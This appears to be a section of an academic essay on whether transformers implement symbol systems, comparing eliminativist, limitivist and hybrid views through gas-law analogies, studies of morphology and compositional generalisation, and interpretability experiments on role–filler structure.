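The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without describing individual molecules. McClelland (2010), in *Emergence in Cognitive Science*, uses gas laws as an example of a simple regularity that arises from complicated interactions. In his view, symbol systems are also approximate descriptions, which sometimes help but miss much of the flexible, graded character of thought. Real gases depart from the law in predictable ways because molecules take up space and attract each other. At low enough temperatures, a gas becomes a liquid, which the law can't explain. An eliminativist similarly expects a network's exceptions to symbolic rules to reveal how it really works.

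Language has many such exceptions. McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues discuss morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, in *Letting structure emerge* (2010). The meaning of "prefabricate" follows from its parts, "corner" has nothing to do with "corn", and "predict" is in between. Experiments suggest that people are sensitive to these differences of degree. In a theory with discrete morphemes, "predict" either has parts or doesn't, whereas a network can represent an intermediate case directly.

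The paper was part of an exchange with Griffiths and others, who at the time defended models that start from the abstract problem. McClelland and colleagues warned that separating the abstract problem from the mechanism makes a theory hard to refute, because its supporters can count every success in its favour and blame every failure on a mechanism they haven't yet described. The same warning applies to anyone who explains a transformer's mistakes as lapses by a symbol system.

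Some interpretability results fit the eliminative reading well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues predicted Gemma's answers about long lists better with a blurred positional pointer than with an exact one, so the deviation from exactness helps explain those answers. However, a formula using only exact pointers already predicted them fairly well.

McCoy and colleagues describe a case in which an equation could summarise a network's vectors even though the network doesn't use it to produce them. Word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, reportedly gave vectors in which *king* − *man* + *woman* was close to *queen*. But it stores the vectors in a lookup table, so if the training data had left out "queen", the system would have had no way to work out its vector. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some networks have compositional representations but fail on new combinations.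 In a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, for example, networks trained on data where "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object.

However, gas laws also give us good reason to keep higher-level explanations. Another commentator on Smolensky, following the philosopher Hilary Putnam, observed that such laws can be more useful than lower-level ones when they hold across large differences in the underlying parts. DISCOVER found role–filler structure in perceptrons, recurrent networks and transformers, and a theory that described only each network's weights would miss this shared structure.

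McClelland and colleagues also go further than the gas comparison supports when they write that symbolic abstractions have "no real basis in the actual processes". Editing a role in GPT-OSS usually changes the output as predicted, much as heating a sealed container raises the pressure as the gas law predicts. So far, these roles look more like temperature than like caloric, the fluid that earlier theories of heat relied on. Physicists kept temperature after they learned about molecules, but they gave up caloric because nothing in the new theory corresponded to it.

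### What "hybrid" adds

In AI, a hybrid usually means a network joined to symbolic components that engineers build in. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that this approach makes the clear prediction that networks without such components will fail at compositional tasks. It reviews results suggesting that ordinary networks can succeed at them. It also criticizes defenders of symbols for often replying that these networks must be implementing symbol systems, without saying what that claim predicts.

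"Hybrid" could mean several things when applied to a trained transformer. Woodfield and Morton distinguish a brain that uses symbols in one part and numerical processing in another from a brain that processes symbols numerically. The first would be a distinct thesis, which predicts that some components are exact and others graded, so disabling the graded ones should remove the errors. The second is implementation if the result is exact and limitivism if it is approximate, so calling it "hybrid" adds nothing. Boleda seems closest to the first when she describes models as alternating between two modes, but she also allows for "everything in between", which makes the claim much harder to test.

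The label "neuro-symbolic" can even cover a view close enough to eliminativism that McClelland could accept much of it. In *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, Silver and Mitchell (2023) call their hypothesis neuro-symbolic. They think symbols help people communicate, guide their own reasoning and learn, but they describe symbols as characterisations of the subsymbolic processes that produce thought.

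Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge, which lies between storing an explicit rule and merely behaving as if one had it. Tacit knowledge requires an internal structure that causes the behaviour the rule describes. A network can fail to meet this condition, which makes the category more precise than "hybrid", a label that often has no such condition. Budding finds preliminary evidence for such a structure in an experiment that changed a model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Berlin. The model then described walking past the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower, so one change affected several related answers.

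### Testing the deviations

If a transformer were a symbol system with random noise, its errors shouldn't depend much on which words fill the roles, but many clearly do. Lake and Baroni's network did worse when a word meant yellow than when it meant green, and language models tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Random noise therefore can't fully explain these errors, although they could come from a separate process that interferes with an accurate one.

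Researchers could check this by separating a model's vector E into the part S that the role–filler equation predicts and the deviation D:

E = S + D

When McCoy and colleagues ran GPT-OSS on S alone, without D, accuracy barely fell. But they used tasks that an ordinary symbolic program could do. A better test would be a task on which the model shows a content effect, such as judging the arguments about roses and trains. If the model stopped favouring believable conclusions when it ran on S alone, the deviations would be causing the bias. If the bias remained, it would have to come from the filler vectors or from how later layers process them.

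Limitivism also implies that the deviations shrink as a network approaches the relevant limit. McCoy and colleagues list several candidates, including unlimited training, unlimited size, unlimited numerical precision and zero noise, but don't choose between them. Until someone specifies the limit, the view is hard to refute, because every real network falls short of all of these.

The evidence on model size and training is mixed. Li and Webb's standard model came to rely on a general signal for the rule only long after it had solved the task, which fits limitivism. Gibson and colleagues found the opposite in some networks, which learned a general method and later replaced it with memorisation. In the Pythia family, the number of name–task pairs that models could keep apart hardly changed between 410 million and 12 billion parameters.

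Repeating the GPT-OSS edits on models of several sizes from one family, and at several points in their training, would test limitivism more directly than comparing task scores, since a model can also score better by learning more heuristics. Limitivism predicts that the success rate of the edits will approach the models' accuracy on unedited inputs as models grow and train. If the success rate levelled off well below that accuracy while the models kept improving at the tasks, the eliminative reading would become more plausible, because the models would be getting better without becoming more symbolic.
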